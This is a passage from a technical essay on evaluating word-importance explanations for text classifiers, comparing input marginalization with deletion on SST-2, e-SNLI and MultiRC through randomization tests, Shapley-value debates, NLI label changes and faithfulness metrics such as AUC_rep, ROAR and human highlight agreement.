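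Predictability can explain why scores change less in size when the classifier changes, because BERT's probabilities, and therefore the factor $1-q$, stay the same. But it cannot explain input marginalization's lower rate of sign changes. The factor is never negative, so the sign depends only on whether $f(x)$ is larger or smaller than $a$. A move from 0.0002 to −0.0002 counts as a sign change, however predictable the word is. Pham and colleagues do not give another explanation for the lower rate.

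The test can reveal that an explanation hardly depends on the classifier, but it cannot show that the more sensitive of two methods is more faithful. Randomising the last layer also changes how the classifier responds to the gap left by a deleted word, so the artefact may have improved deletion's result in this test. No one knows how much a correct explanation should change when the last layer is random.

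The outcome also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained image classifiers on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Two gradient-based methods passed the test, and their explanations highlighted the right object and looked clearly different from those for a random network. The paper concluded that the task itself can confound the results. Nobody has repeated Pham and colleagues' comparison on texts built this way.

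### Whether a redundant word deserves a score

Harbecke defends near-zero scores on the grounds that a predictable word adds little information. This defence fits "hot" well, because readers can tell that it is the word missing from "A group of people prepare … air balloons for takeoff".

But the classifier may not use the rest of the text as BERT does. Suppose a badly trained classifier responds to "hot" and ignores "air balloons". "Hot" would score close to zero because BERT can restore it, and "air" and "balloons" would score zero because the classifier ignores them. The scores would therefore not show a developer that "hot" produced the prediction.

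Researchers who use Shapley values have had a similar dispute over how to fill in missing features. Conditional removal draws values that are probable given the remaining features, while interventional removal draws values without regard to them. Input marginalization is conditional removal applied to one word at a time.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue against conditional removal using the example of a model with two inputs, which are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always identical in the data. The model returns the first input and ignores the second. The table extends their calculation to leave-one-out for an example in which both inputs are 1.

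| Feature | Leave-one-out, conditional | Shapley value, conditional | Leave-one-out, interventional | Shapley value, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input (used) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second input (ignored) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional Shapley values divide the credit equally between the two inputs, although the model never uses the second. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. In their view, a model's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding things in the world are related, so an explanation should show the effect of setting one input while leaving the others unchanged, as interventional removal does.

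If a classifier ignores a word, every replacement gives the same output and input marginalization scores the word zero, so the method avoids the fault they criticise. But an input that the model relies on completely can also score zero, as the first column shows. A high score is therefore good evidence that the classifier responds to the word, while a low score may mean only that BERT could guess it. With deletion, the high scores are doubtful because they may come from the gap left by the deleted word.

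Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional removal in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, because interventional removal combines feature values that never occur together, and a neural network's behaviour on such inputs is uncontrolled. They also show that interventional removal can hide a bias. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and retrained networks agreed on 98.5% of the data, yet the interventional Shapley value for sex was zero in the retrained one. The conditional values were similar for both networks, because other features still carried the information about sex.

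According to Frye and colleagues, conditional removal measures how far a model depends on the information in a feature, even if the model gets that information from other features. Two classifiers that agree on every real text therefore receive the same explanation, even if one relies on "hot" and the other relies on "air balloons". This makes the method more useful to an auditor who wants to know how a system treats real inputs than to a developer who wants to know which word the network used.

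In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude from two experiments that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. In the first, a model predicted whether loan applicants would default. The researchers set each applicant's highest-scored features to their average values, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much further when they chose the features by interventional scores. In the second, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They identified more of the 40 with conditional scores, because the model used only some genes from each correlated group and conditional removal gave the others part of the credit.

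The result of the loan experiment was almost inevitable, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly the feature's interventional score. Still, Chen and colleagues' advice seems sound. They recommend being true to the model for most explanations, because the aim is usually to explain the model itself. Faithfulness, as defined for text classifiers, is the same aim, so their advice supports Pham and colleagues' position.

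Chen and colleagues studied linear models, which respond to a feature in the same way on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so interventional removal causes few problems for them. Their work therefore does not settle whether to use it for text. With a fine-tuned BERT, interventional removal reintroduces the unfamiliar inputs that averaging is supposed to avoid, whether it replaces a word with a fixed filler or with another word chosen without regard to context.

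I. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues describe the same dilemma in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Conditional removal needs a second model of how the features are related, and interventional removal produces out-of-distribution inputs. Chen and colleagues note that the two agree when features are independent, but words in a sentence rarely are. In 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still presented choosing between them as a modelling decision, often the most consequential one.

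### Leaving the original word out

A simple remedy would be to leave the original word out of the average and divide by the total probability of the remaining candidates. The average is then $a$ instead of $m$, and the score is $f(x) - a$, without the factor $1-q$. Pham and colleagues consider this but reject it because, when BERT gives the original word a probability near 1, all the alternatives are implausible, and inserting them produces out-of-distribution text again.

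In the balloon sentence, the alternatives to "hot" have a total probability of about 0.0003, so dividing by that total multiplies their weights by more than 3,000. "Compressed" would make up roughly a third of the average, so the score of "hot" would depend heavily on how the classifier handles "compressed air balloons". Any error in BERT's estimates for these rare candidates would grow by the same factor. Sometimes there are few candidates to average. BERT's probability for "front" in "in front of a large crowd" rounds to 1.0000, so at most four other candidates can pass Kim and colleagues' threshold of 10⁻⁵.

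The remedy works better for words that are only fairly predictable. In "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "for" a probability of 0.87 and "to" 0.09. When "for" is excluded, "to" receives two thirds of the remaining probability, and it fits the sentence well. But replacements become less plausible gradually as $q$ rises, so any cut-off between the two treatments would be arbitrary.

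Another option is to keep the original word in the average and show $q$ next to the score. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates the influence of the model from that of the dependence between features. For a single word, the formula $(1-q)[f(x)-a]$ already separates the two. With a score of 0.0003 and a $q$ of 0.9997, the alternatives completely reverse the prediction, but hardly anyone would write them there. With the same score and a $q$ of 0.10, the classifier barely responds to the word.

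## Removing words from a premise and a hypothesis

A natural language inference classifier judges how two texts relate, so the effect of a word depends on both texts. Removing the word can leave nothing to compare, and replacing it with another plausible word can change the correct label. Replacement can also do this in sentiment classification, where changing "forced" to "warm" turns a complaint into praise. Swapping one unemotional noun for another rarely changes the sentiment of a review, but it often changes the label of an entailment pair.

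### When the correct label changes

Pham and colleagues compare explanations with human highlights on an e-SNLI pair whose premise is "Two men dressed in black practicing martial arts on a gym floor". The hypothesis, "Two men are doing martial arts", follows from it. The constructed examples in the table show what happens to the correct label when someone changes "men" in only one of the two texts, assuming that both describe the same scene.

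| In place of "men" | Correct label if changed in the hypothesis | Correct label if changed in the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Entailment | Neutral |
| [MASK] | None, because the claim is incomplete | Neutral |
| people | Entailment | Neutral |
| policemen | Neutral | Entailment |
| women | Contradiction | Contradiction |

Deleting "men" from the hypothesis leaves "Two are doing martial arts", which the premise still supports. If "men" is deleted from the premise instead, the premise no longer supports the hypothesis, because the two people in black could be women. Replacing "men" with [MASK] in the hypothesis makes it unclear what the premise would have to support, but the classifier must still assign probabilities to three labels.

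The last three rows depend on how the new word relates to "men". *NatLogAttack* (2023), which generates test sentences for entailment models, lists such relations. For example, "bird" implies "animal" and excludes "dog". Similarly, "men" implies "people" and excludes "women". Replacing "men" with a broader word in the hypothesis or a narrower one in the premise therefore preserves the entailment.

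A real classifier shows the same asymmetry under deletion. Pham and colleagues took the premise "Two women having drinks and smoking cigarettes at the bar." and the hypothesis "Two women are at a bar.", and deleted each of the 18 tokens in turn. Their BERT classifier changed its answer only once, when "women" was deleted from the premise. It then gave neutral a probability of 0.93, and neutral is arguably the right answer for the shortened pair. Deleting "women" from the hypothesis left the probability of entailment at 0.98. The high score of "women" in the premise is therefore poor evidence of an artefact, since a perfect classifier would arguably have changed its answer too. Deleting "bar" from the hypothesis lowered the probability of entailment from 0.99 to 0.54, but "Two women are at a ." makes no complete claim, so there is no correct probability to compare this with.

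### Averaging over different labels

Input marginalization replaces the removed word with real words, so it averages over pairs whose correct labels differ. Suppose a language model assigns these invented probabilities to words that could fill the position of "men" in the martial-arts hypothesis: "men" 0.50, "people" 0.20, "women" 0.20 and "policemen" 0.10. Suppose also that the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 1. Its average output is then 0.70 for entailment, 0.20 for contradiction and 0.10 for neutral. As a probability difference, "men" scores 0.30 for entailment, −0.20 for contradiction and −0.10 for neutral.

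This helps show whether the classifier's answer depends on who is doing the martial arts. A cruder classifier might answer "entailment" whenever "martial arts" occurs in both texts. It would give the same answer for all four candidates, so "men" would score zero. Deletion would not distinguish the two classifiers, because both would label "Two are doing martial arts" an entailment.

The score is confusing if one reads it as the support that "men" gives to entailment. For a perfect classifier, 0.30 is the total probability that the language model assigns to words that change the label. If the hypothesis had said "people", that word would also have scored 0.30, although it makes a weaker claim that is easier to support.

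Accuracy figures from Pham and colleagues suggest that label changes are common in practice. On SST, deleting one token lowered their classifier's accuracy by 3.52 points, while replacing it using BERT lowered accuracy by only 2.20. On e-SNLI the losses were 4.92 and 4.86 points, so replacing the token was barely better than deleting it. One likely reason is that a fluent replacement often makes the original label wrong.

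### Words that occur in both texts

The language model can often copy a missing word from the other text. If access to the premise raises the model's probability for "men" in the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.95 and lowers the other candidates' probabilities in proportion, the score for entailment falls from 0.30 to 0.03, even though the classifier has not changed.

One of Pham and colleagues' examples pairs "The two farmers are working on a piece of John Deere equipment" with "John Deere equipment is being worked on by two farmers". BERT predicts "equipment" with a probability of 0.9877, so the word's score cannot exceed 0.0123. In a larger test, reported in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) asked a current language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to restore one hidden content word in benchmark items. On tasks with two texts, it found the exact word in 43% to 70% of cases.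 When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%.

Marginalization tends to give low scores to hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, because the language model can predict them from the premise. These shared words are often what makes the hypothesis follow from the premise, so the scores understate their importance to an entailment. The problem is smaller for contradictions, which usually depend on words that differ between the texts. Hiding the premise from the language model while it predicts hypothesis words would raise the scores of shared words, but more of the candidate words would then make no sense beside the premise.

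### Hypothesis words with twice the score

Kim and colleagues applied input marginalization to an LSTM trained on SNLI. Their examples look sensible. In one, the premise is "a man with wild hair rocks a show playing a guitar center stage", and the contradicting hypothesis is "the bald man played the drums". The sentences conflict over both the hair and the instrument, and the scores suggest that the LSTM relied more on the hair. They compared marginalization with erasure quantitatively on SST-2 but not on SNLI, so their results don't measure how much marginalization helps with entailment.

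Across 500 explanations, tokens in the hypothesis scored about twice as high as tokens in the premise. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned to attend more to the hypothesis because SNLI repeats its premises and varies the hypotheses. Each premise appears with hypotheses of all three labels, so the premise alone barely helps predict the label. But this can only be part of the reason, because a classifier that compared the two texts would need "wild hair" as much as "bald" to find the contradiction.

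Classifiers can also predict SNLI labels from the hypotheses alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on single words and word pairs from the hypotheses. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on the hypotheses.

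| Dataset | Always choosing the commonest label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | about 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | about 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Both SNLI figures are higher than the 63% that Kim and colleagues' LSTM reached with the premise and hypothesis together. The LSTM could have reached that accuracy without using the premise, although the figures do not prove that it did.

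The cues come from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and had to invent one sentence for each label, and they took shortcuts. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction is that she is "not taking money", and the neutral hypothesis adds that she sells them to provide for her family. Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" strongly suggest contradiction, and so does "sleeping", because it conflicts with almost any activity. Pairs written by language models have similar cues, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

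More accurate classifiers use these cues as well. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The hypothesis-only classifier got every pair in the second group wrong, so this model must also have used the premise there.

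The twofold difference in average scores could arise simply because many premise words are irrelevant to the hypothesis. Kim and colleagues' premise about the guitarist has 13 words, and its three hypotheses have six to eight. Much of the premise, such as "center stage", has no bearing on whether the man is bald. Even an ideal classifier would give such words scores near zero, which would lower the premise average. To rule out this explanation, one would have to limit the comparison to premise words that the hypothesis takes up.

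### Reliance on the hypothesis or reaction to the gap

We would expect low premise scores and high hypothesis scores from a classifier that relies on the hypothesis. These scores could also arise if gaps in a short text disturb the classifier more than gaps in a long one. Marginalization largely avoids this effect, but deletion and fixed fillers do not.

Deletion also shortens the hypothesis, and in SNLI the length of a hypothesis is itself a cue to the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the hypotheses with at most five tokens are entailments, while about half of those with at least 12 are neutral. A classifier that has learned this may move towards entailment when any hypothesis word is deleted. The classifier does rely on length, but leave-one-out would attribute that effect to whichever word is missing. Replacing the word with [MASK] avoids this error because it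 keeps the length constant.

Replacing the premise with one from another pair would test for reliance on the hypothesis without removing any words. If the classifier still labelled "Two men are doing martial arts" an entailment when the premise was about a woman selling bamboo sticks, it would not be using the premise. The combination would still be unusual, since each SNLI hypothesis was written for its own premise.

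In input reduction, Feng and colleagues left the premise intact and repeatedly removed the least important word from the hypothesis for as long as the predicted label stayed the same. They estimated importance from the network's gradients to save time, and followed up to five alternative removals at each step to look for the shortest remnant. On SNLI the remnants averaged 1.50 words. For the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", the network labelled the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction with a probability of 0.977. It still predicted contradiction, with a probability of 0.706, when only "dancing" was left. The man and woman in the premise are dancing, so the correct label for this fragment, if it has one, is entailment.

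Feng and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label original and reduced pairs that the network had classified correctly.

| Correct label | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred the remnant to random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| Neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| Contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |

For the last column, the workers chose between the remnant and an equally short random selection of words from the same hypothesis. They had almost no preference, so the words that were enough for the network looked arbitrary to people. But the workers' accuracy fell mainly on entailment. Neutral is a natural answer to a fragment that claims nothing definite, and the workers still recognised three in five contradictions, perhaps because a single word like "sleeping" can reveal the contradiction.

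Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, meaning that the network never learned to lower its probabilities on meaningless inputs. They distinguish their result from the hypothesis-only findings because they shortened the hypothesis at test time and did not train a model without the premise. However, overconfidence is hard to separate from learned associations between words and labels. When they gave 150 remnants to a network with a different design, it chose the same label 81.3% of the time. The networks should have agreed far less often if each reacted to fragments arbitrarily, so both had probably learned the same associations from SNLI. Input reduction also searches for the inputs on which a network is least likely to change its label, so the remnants are not typical erased inputs.

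### Entailment on models of 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Kim and colleagues' analysis on a current entailment model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis come closest to separating a model's reliance on words from the artefacts of removing them, though they measure accuracy rather than scoring individual words. They removed whole classes of words from several benchmarks and tested eight large language models alongside fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa.

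Removing words pushed many of the models towards one answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs, compared with 52% before. This is missingness bias. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for it by averaging each label's score over all the pairs with words removed and subtracting that average before choosing the highest score. The correction reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on MNLI from 28.2 points to 20.9, so about a quarter of the apparent loss came from the shift towards one label. One could correct leave-one-out scores in a similar way by subtracting a filler's average effect on each class, but this would remove only the part of the artefact that is common to all texts.

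To find out what the models relied on, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 316 premise-hypothesis pairs that no model could have seen in training. Some imitated the style of MNLI, and the others avoided its best-known cues. The table gives the share of above-chance performance that the models kept after words were removed.

| What remains of both texts | Pairs in the style of MNLI | Pairs without the cues |
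|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Every model did better on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs when nouns were removed. The order reversed in all seven models tested with function words removed, including "not" and "never". A general sensitivity to broken text could not easily produce this reversal, because both kinds of pairs lost the same classes of words. The reversal is good evidence that the models use the cues when they are present. The models do not depend on the cues, however, since they labelled 93% to 98% of the intact cue-free pairs correctly. The new pairs also have weaknesses, since most had a single human annotator and the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

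A second study, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), does score individual words. It explained a language model with 0.8 billion parameters on 100 examples per task, including e-SNLI, and compared deletion with [MASK]. For KernelSHAP, removing the highest-scored words lowered the probability by 0.658 with deletion and 0.584 with [MASK]. The study takes the smaller fall as confirmation that [MASK] creates out-of-distribution inputs and worse explanations. But an artefact that disturbs the model should make the fall larger, so the smaller fall could equally mean that [MASK] disturbed this model less than deletion did.

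## Testing whether marginalization explains better than erasure

Most of the evidence on whether marginalization explains better than erasure comes from tests that also remove or replace words, so out-of-distribution artefacts can distort both the tests and the explanations.

### What the tests measure

The deletion metric removes the highest-scored tokens one at a time and records the probability of the predicted class after each step, which gives a deletion curve. A good ranking should make the curve fall early, so the area under it should be small. When the curve's width is scaled to 1, this area is the average probability along the curve.

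Suppose that removing four tokens one at a time in the order of one ranking lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, while using another ranking lowers it to 0.95, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. The areas under the curves are 0.42 and 0.66, although the curves end close together. A related measure, AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), averages the fall in probability, so higher values are better. Its simplest form uses only the total fall at a chosen point. After all four removals, this is 0.83 for the first ranking and 0.78 for the second.

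Kim and colleagues objected that deleting words during the test again produces out-of-distribution inputs. Their own metric, AUC_rep, which they used to compare [PAD] with [UNK], replaces tokens with samples from BERT instead. It stops at 20% of tokens because BERT might predict badly with more words missing.

Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced two further measures in 2020. Let $r$ be the set of words that an explanation ranks highest:

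$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r}) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should lower the predicted probability. Sufficiency should be low, because keeping only those words should preserve it. Suppose a classifier gives "a brilliant, superb film" a 0.99 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.97 without "brilliant" and 0.98 with "brilliant" alone, so an explanation that selects only "brilliant" has an excellent sufficiency of 0.01 but a poor comprehensiveness of 0.02. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) criticises both measures for treating all selected words alike, regardless of their importance scores.

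*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also lists a check on whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction on the text and its prediction on a baseline. This check is of little use here because leave-one-out scores need not add up to that difference.

In ROAR, Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, a lower accuracy after retraining is supposed to mean a better explanation.

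Other tests compare the scores with words that people marked as important. Pham and colleagues give the example of a favourable review that begins "Mr. Tsai is a very original artist". Their published ratios are consistent with people highlighting four tokens, deletion selecting five tokens that included all four of those, and marginalization selecting three that included only one of them.

| Measure | Definition | Deletion | Marginalization |
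|---|---|---|---|
| IoU (intersection over union) | Shared tokens ÷ tokens in either selection | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Precision | Shared tokens ÷ tokens the method selected | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Recall | Shared tokens ÷ tokens people selected | 4/4 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.89 | 0.29 |

### The original case for marginalization

Kim and colleagues made three quantitative comparisons, all on SST-2.

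| Measurement | Marginalization | [UNK] | [PAD] |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC_rep, 700 sentences (lower is better) | 0.4972 | 0.5170 | 0.5284 |
| Share of positive words among the ten highest scores, 100 sentences | 0.72 | not given | 0.64 |
| Average score of neutral words, 500 explanations | 0.053 | not given | 0.175 |

Marginalization does better than erasure on AUC_rep, by 0.020 and 0.031. Kim and colleagues give no margin of error, so it is hard to say how reliable these differences are.

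SST-2 includes sentiment tags for individual words, and the overlap of 0.72 is the proportion of positive-tagged words that are among the ten with the highest scores. SST-2 texts average about 20 tokens, so ten randomly chosen tokens would include about half of the positive words, and all of them in a text of ten tokens or fewer. Both 0.72 and 0.64 are therefore modest results.

The scores of neutral words are more informative about the artefact. Words without sentiment scored more than three times as high with [PAD] as with marginalization, as one would expect if the strange filler raises the scores of unimportant words in confident predictions. But marginalization also lowers the scores of predictable words, and many neutral words, such as articles and prepositions, are predictable. To tell whether marginalization reduces the artefact or lowers scores in general, one would also need the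 average score of the emotional words, which Kim and colleagues do not report.

*Interpretation of NLP Models with Input Marginalization*, a student project by Mehta, Patwardhan and colleagues at the University of Washington, found the same order on AUC_rep. They trained new classifiers, one run each, and obtained 0.4834 for marginalization, 0.5328 for [UNK] and 0.5608 for [PAD]. Some words received odd scores, such as a negative score for "great" in a positive sentence.

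Their written definition of the test differs from the original by replacing tokens with [PAD] instead of samples from BERT, and by starting with the lowest-scored tokens. Elsewhere they write that they replaced high-scored tokens, so the definition may contain a mistake. But if the software followed the definition, the result would have the opposite meaning. Replacing unimportant tokens first should leave the probability high, so a larger area would be better and [PAD] would have performed best. Their code is public, but the paper alone does not establish that the original result holds.

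### The order reverses with the test

Pham and colleagues reproduced the AUC_rep result with BERT classifiers and added two comparisons that the original study lacked. They included leave-one-out by plain deletion among the methods, and they used the ordinary deletion metric alongside BERT replacement. Every value in the table is an area under the curve, and lower is better.

| Dataset and language model | What the test does | Marginalization | [PAD] | [UNK] | Deletion |
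|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | Replaces tokens | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| SST-2, BERT | Deletes tokens | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | Replaces tokens | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | Deletes tokens | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | Replaces tokens | 0.4798 | 0.5037 | 0.5087 | 0.4998 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | Deletes tokens | 0.4981 | 0.4524 | 0.4595 | 0.4416 |

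Marginalization ranks first in every test that replaces tokens. In the three tests that delete tokens, deletion ranks first and marginalization last. In the RoBERTa rows, RoBERTa supplied the replacement words instead of BERT. The results for plain deletion also changed, although deleting words requires no language model, so something else must have differed, perhaps the classifier.

In the first row, marginalization leads [PAD] by only 0.005. Two versions of marginalization differ by more than that in the same test. The version with Kim and colleagues' threshold of 10⁻⁵ scored 0.4824, and the ten-candidate version scored 0.4922. In the deletion test, deletion leads marginalization by much more, 0.049 on SST-2 and 0.141 on e-SNLI, but these leads are weak evidence if the test is biased.

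### Why sharing a replacement helps

Leave-one-out by deletion gives its highest score to the token whose deletion leaves the lowest probability. The deletion metric first deletes the highest-scored token and records the probability that remains, so no other method can do better at this step.

The same argument applies to marginalization under AUC_rep. If the test replaces token $i$ with a word sampled from BERT, the average probability after the replacement is $m_i$, and marginalization ranks tokens by $m_i$, lowest first. Its first choice is therefore the best possible on average, apart from the effect of the candidates it leaves out to save time. This holds only for the first choice, since later effects depend on which words have already been replaced. But 20% of a 20-token text is only four tokens, so the first choice has a large influence on the result.

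In "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the word "forced" scores low under deletion but high when BERT supplies the replacements. For the same classifier, an explanation that ranks "forced" first would therefore do badly at the first step of the deletion metric and well at the first step of AUC_rep.

AUC_rep also gives marginalization an advantage when words are predictable, such as "hot" in "hot air balloons". BERT almost always restores "hot", so replacing it usually leaves the text unchanged. Marginalization avoids wasting a step on this by ranking the word low. Deletion might rank "hot" first, and would then score worse on AUC_rep even if the classifier relied on the word completely.

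The match is less exact in Pham and colleagues' version of the test, which inserts BERT's most probable word instead of a random sample. This may be one reason marginalization's leads were smaller than deletion's.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already shown the same bias in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, using three methods on a BERT classifier for SST-2. The third method, HEDGE, scores a phrase by replacing all other words with [PAD] and measuring how far the prediction is from the boundary between the classes.

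| Test | Deletion | Marginalization | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Deletes important words, area (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replaces important words using BERT, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replaces important words using BERT, area (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
| Pads unimportant words, AOPC variant (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |
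| Pads unimportant words, area (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

HEDGE is last in four tests and first in the two that use its own kind of padding. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure how similar an explanation method is to the test, and that researchers should not use them to compare methods. That conclusion seems right for deletion and marginalization. Deletion is slightly ahead in the padding tests, but those tests are not neutral between the two, because a [PAD] token is more like a deletion than like a plausible word.

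Pham and colleagues point out that the bias in deletion curves also applies, in principle, to comprehensiveness, sufficiency and insertion. Insertion starts from an empty text and adds the highest-scored words first. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes the baseline as an important parameter of any such metric that significantly affects the result.

The problem persists in current language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, a method that scores features by setting them to zero, should in theory be the upper bound in deletion and insertion tests. The paper measures how often the predicted label changes instead of how far its probability falls, which may weaken Value Zeroing's advantage. But a method that finds the most damaging removals will still tend to find those that change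 the label.

### Retraining on the altered texts

Pham and colleagues used ROAR to avoid the shared-replacement bias. For SST-2, they deleted the highest-scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the tokens from every text and trained five new classifiers on the shortened texts. In another version, they used BERT to replace these tokens instead of deleting them. With the texts unchanged, the classifiers reached 92.6% accuracy.

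| Share of tokens and treatment | Deletion scores | Marginalization scores | Random tokens | p-value, deletion against marginalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, deleted | 74.59% | 76.22% | 89.22% | 0.037 |
| 20%, deleted | 68.94% | 70.07% | 87.75% | 0.174 |
| 30%, deleted | 67.89% | 66.54% | 85.62% | 0.197 |
| 10%, replaced | 76.79% | 77.36% | 89.38% | 0.267 |
| 20%, replaced | 71.95% | 71.56% | 88.23% | 0.631 |
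| 30%, replaced | 67.62% | 67.68% | 85.21% | 0.925 |

Both methods find words that matter for the task, since removing the words they identify lowers accuracy by 12 to 19 points more than removing random tokens. The difference between the methods is small. It is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only in the first row, where it favours deletion.

Even that result is weak, because it is one of six comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 26% of the time. A simple correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0083. ROAR therefore gives no good reason to prefer either method and does not support the original claim for marginalization.

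A new classifier may also use the altered texts in ways that the old one did not. For example, a favourable review might read "dull at first but brilliant" and an unfavourable one "brilliant at first but dull". A perfect explanation might select "brilliant" in the favourable review and "dull" in the unfavourable one. Deleting these words leaves "dull" in the favourable review and "brilliant" in the unfavourable one. With enough reviews of this kind, the new classifier could learn to treat "dull" as a sign of praise. Its accuracy would stay high, and the test would penalise the explanation even though it chose the right words.

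### Agreement with human highlights

Pham and colleagues also compared explanations from deletion and marginalization with human annotations, a test that doesn't require running the classifier again on altered text. Each pair of scores below lists deletion first and marginalization second, and higher scores are better.

| Dataset | IoU | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.276 / 0.238 | 0.476 / 0.513 | 0.608 / 0.525 | 0.534 / 0.519 |
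| e-SNLI, marked by at least two annotators | 0.342 / 0.332 | 0.487 / 0.460 | 0.616 / 0.609 | 0.544 / 0.524 |
| e-SNLI, marked by all three | 0.341 / 0.281 | 0.469 / 0.381 | 0.588 / 0.570 | 0.521 / 0.457 |
| MultiRC | 0.089 / 0.044 | 0.194 / 0.178 | 0.288 / 0.063 | 0.232 / 0.093 |

Deletion has higher IoU and F1 than marginalization in every row. Marginalization has higher precision on SST, but it also selected fewer tokens there (30% of each text, compared with 40% for deletion and 37% for the annotators), which tends to raise precision and lower recall.

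Pham and colleagues selected the tokens whose scores were above a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and reported the best one for each method. On MultiRC, the lowest threshold, 0.05, was best for both methods. Marginalization's average absolute score there was only 0.02, so most of its scores probably fell below every threshold. It selected 6% of the tokens, while people had marked 16%. A lower threshold, or a comparison that used only the order of the scores, might have narrowed the gap considerably.

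Another disadvantage of MultiRC is that its annotators marked whole sentences, and the test counts every token in a marked sentence as important. An explanation that picked out only the two decisive words in a sentence would therefore have low recall.

The treatment of small scores may also explain why Kim and colleagues found better overlap for marginalization. They always took the ten highest scores, so the size of the scores made no difference. They also compared marginalization with [PAD] rather than plain deletion, and used sentiment tags for single words, while Pham and colleagues used annotated phrases as well. Both findings may therefore be right. Pham and colleagues' e-SNLI results are harder to explain by the size of the scores, since the two methods had equal average scores there and marginalization selected more tokens than deletion.

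However, human highlights measure plausibility, and a model can depart far from human reasoning. Ju and colleagues tested a BERT model that answers multiple-choice questions about a document. When they replaced each question with an empty string, the model still chose the same answer 64% of the time. For many of these answers, a faithful explanation would give the question little weight, while a human annotator would surely mark it. An empty question is also an unusual input, but if the answer stays the same, the question was at least not necessary.

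Ju and colleagues give human agreement some weight. Neither deletion nor marginalization uses the human annotations, so any agreement beyond chance must come from the classifier or, for marginalization, from the language model. Deletion agrees better with the annotations on e-SNLI, which is some evidence that it detects what the classifier learned from the task. This is not evidence that a low score is wrong for any particular word the annotators highlighted, because the classifier may have ignored that word.

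The randomization test showed that marginalization scores react less to changes in the classifier, but this test has its own limits. Pham and colleagues can therefore reasonably say they found no evidence that marginalization is better. Their results do not establish that deletion is more faithful.

### Using translations instead of gaps

Translation can change an input while keeping it well-formed. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) explained the predictions of multilingual entailment classifiers on English sentence pairs and on their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They matched the words across languages. For example, they added the scores of "20" and "Uhr" and compared the sum with the score of "8pm". A method does well if matching words have similar ranks in both languages.

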